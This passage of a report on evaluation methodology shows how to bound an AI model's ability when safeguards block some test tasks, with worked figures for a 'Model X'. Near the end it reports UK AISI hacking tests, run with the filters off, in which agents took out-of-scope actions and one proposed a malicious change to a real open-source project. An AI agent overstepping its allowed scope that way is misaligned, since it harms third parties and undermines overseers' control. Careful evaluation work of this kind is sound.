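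The laboratory writes harmless versions of 50 of the 71 blocked tasks, and Model X solves 30 of them. On 40 other tasks that Model X had attempted, its results on the original and harmless versions agree 34 times, which suggests that the versions are fairly well matched. If Model X would have solved the same 30 tasks in their original form, its total rises to 113. The total could be as high as 134 if it could also have solved all 21 remaining blocked tasks.

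Three weeks later, after the developer has adjusted the filter, the laboratory repeats the test in the same harness. This time the safeguards block 48 tasks. Model X solves 78 of the 120 tasks that they blocked in neither run, compared with 77 before, so the model itself has probably not changed. It now attempts 32 of the 71 tasks blocked in the first run and solves 19 of them. That is 59%, close to the 60% it solved on the harmless versions. Adding those 19 to the original 83 gives 102 solved tasks. The safeguards blocked 39 tasks in both runs, so Model X has never been free to attempt them.

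| Measure | Tasks out of 200 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for a user with fallback on | 95 | 47.5% |
| Solved by Model X alone, blocks as failures | 83 | 41.5% |
| Solved by Model X alone, blocked tasks excluded | 83 of 129 | 64.3% |
| Range for underlying ability, first run | 83 to 154 | 41.5% to 77.0% |
| Range using both runs | 102 to 141 | 51.0% to 70.5% |
| Estimate using the harmless versions | 113 to 134 | 56.5% to 67.0% |

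From the first run, the laboratory is entitled to publish this sentence:

"With its safeguards on, Model X solved 83 of the 200 tasks by itself and failed 46. Refusals, filters or fallback affected the other 71, so its underlying ability on this set in this harness is between 41.5% and 77.0%."

The report can add the narrower ranges if it explains how they were calculated. It should not say that Model X can repair 46% of insecure programs, because the harness's original figure includes another model's work and counts blocks as failures. It also should not present 64.3% in the headline as Model X's ability, because that figure leaves out more than a third of the test.

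The range accounts for the blocks but not for sampling error, which is about 7 points in either direction for a score of 41.5% on 200 tasks. The laboratory should add that error if it wants to make a claim about similar tasks in general.

### Where the procedure can fail

Harmless tasks may share a skill with the blocked ones but require different knowledge. If a developer had removed text about dangerous pathogens from the training data, its model might do well on every harmless version and still fail the blocked tasks. The check on 40 attempted tasks wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only subjects that the safeguards let through. Evaluators should therefore report the estimate from harmless tasks alongside the wider range, not in place of it.

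A developer may also deny the access that step 7 needs. Time is another constraint, since METR describes its own method as labor-intensive, and reading 46 failures from one model is much easier than reading thousands from nine. A laboratory with a small budget should prioritize accurate records, because it can read stored transcripts later but can't recover a stop reason that its software didn't save.

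Turning the safeguards off can also be dangerous. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports on hacking tests in which UK AISI gave agents internet access and disabled the cyber misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. One agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models, and it has since changed the security of its test environment.

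The filters might not have prevented all of those actions, and isolating the test from the internet would also have reduced the risk. But an evaluator who can't reliably isolate a hacking test should leave the filters on, even if they block so many tasks that the published range is 60 or 70 points wide.
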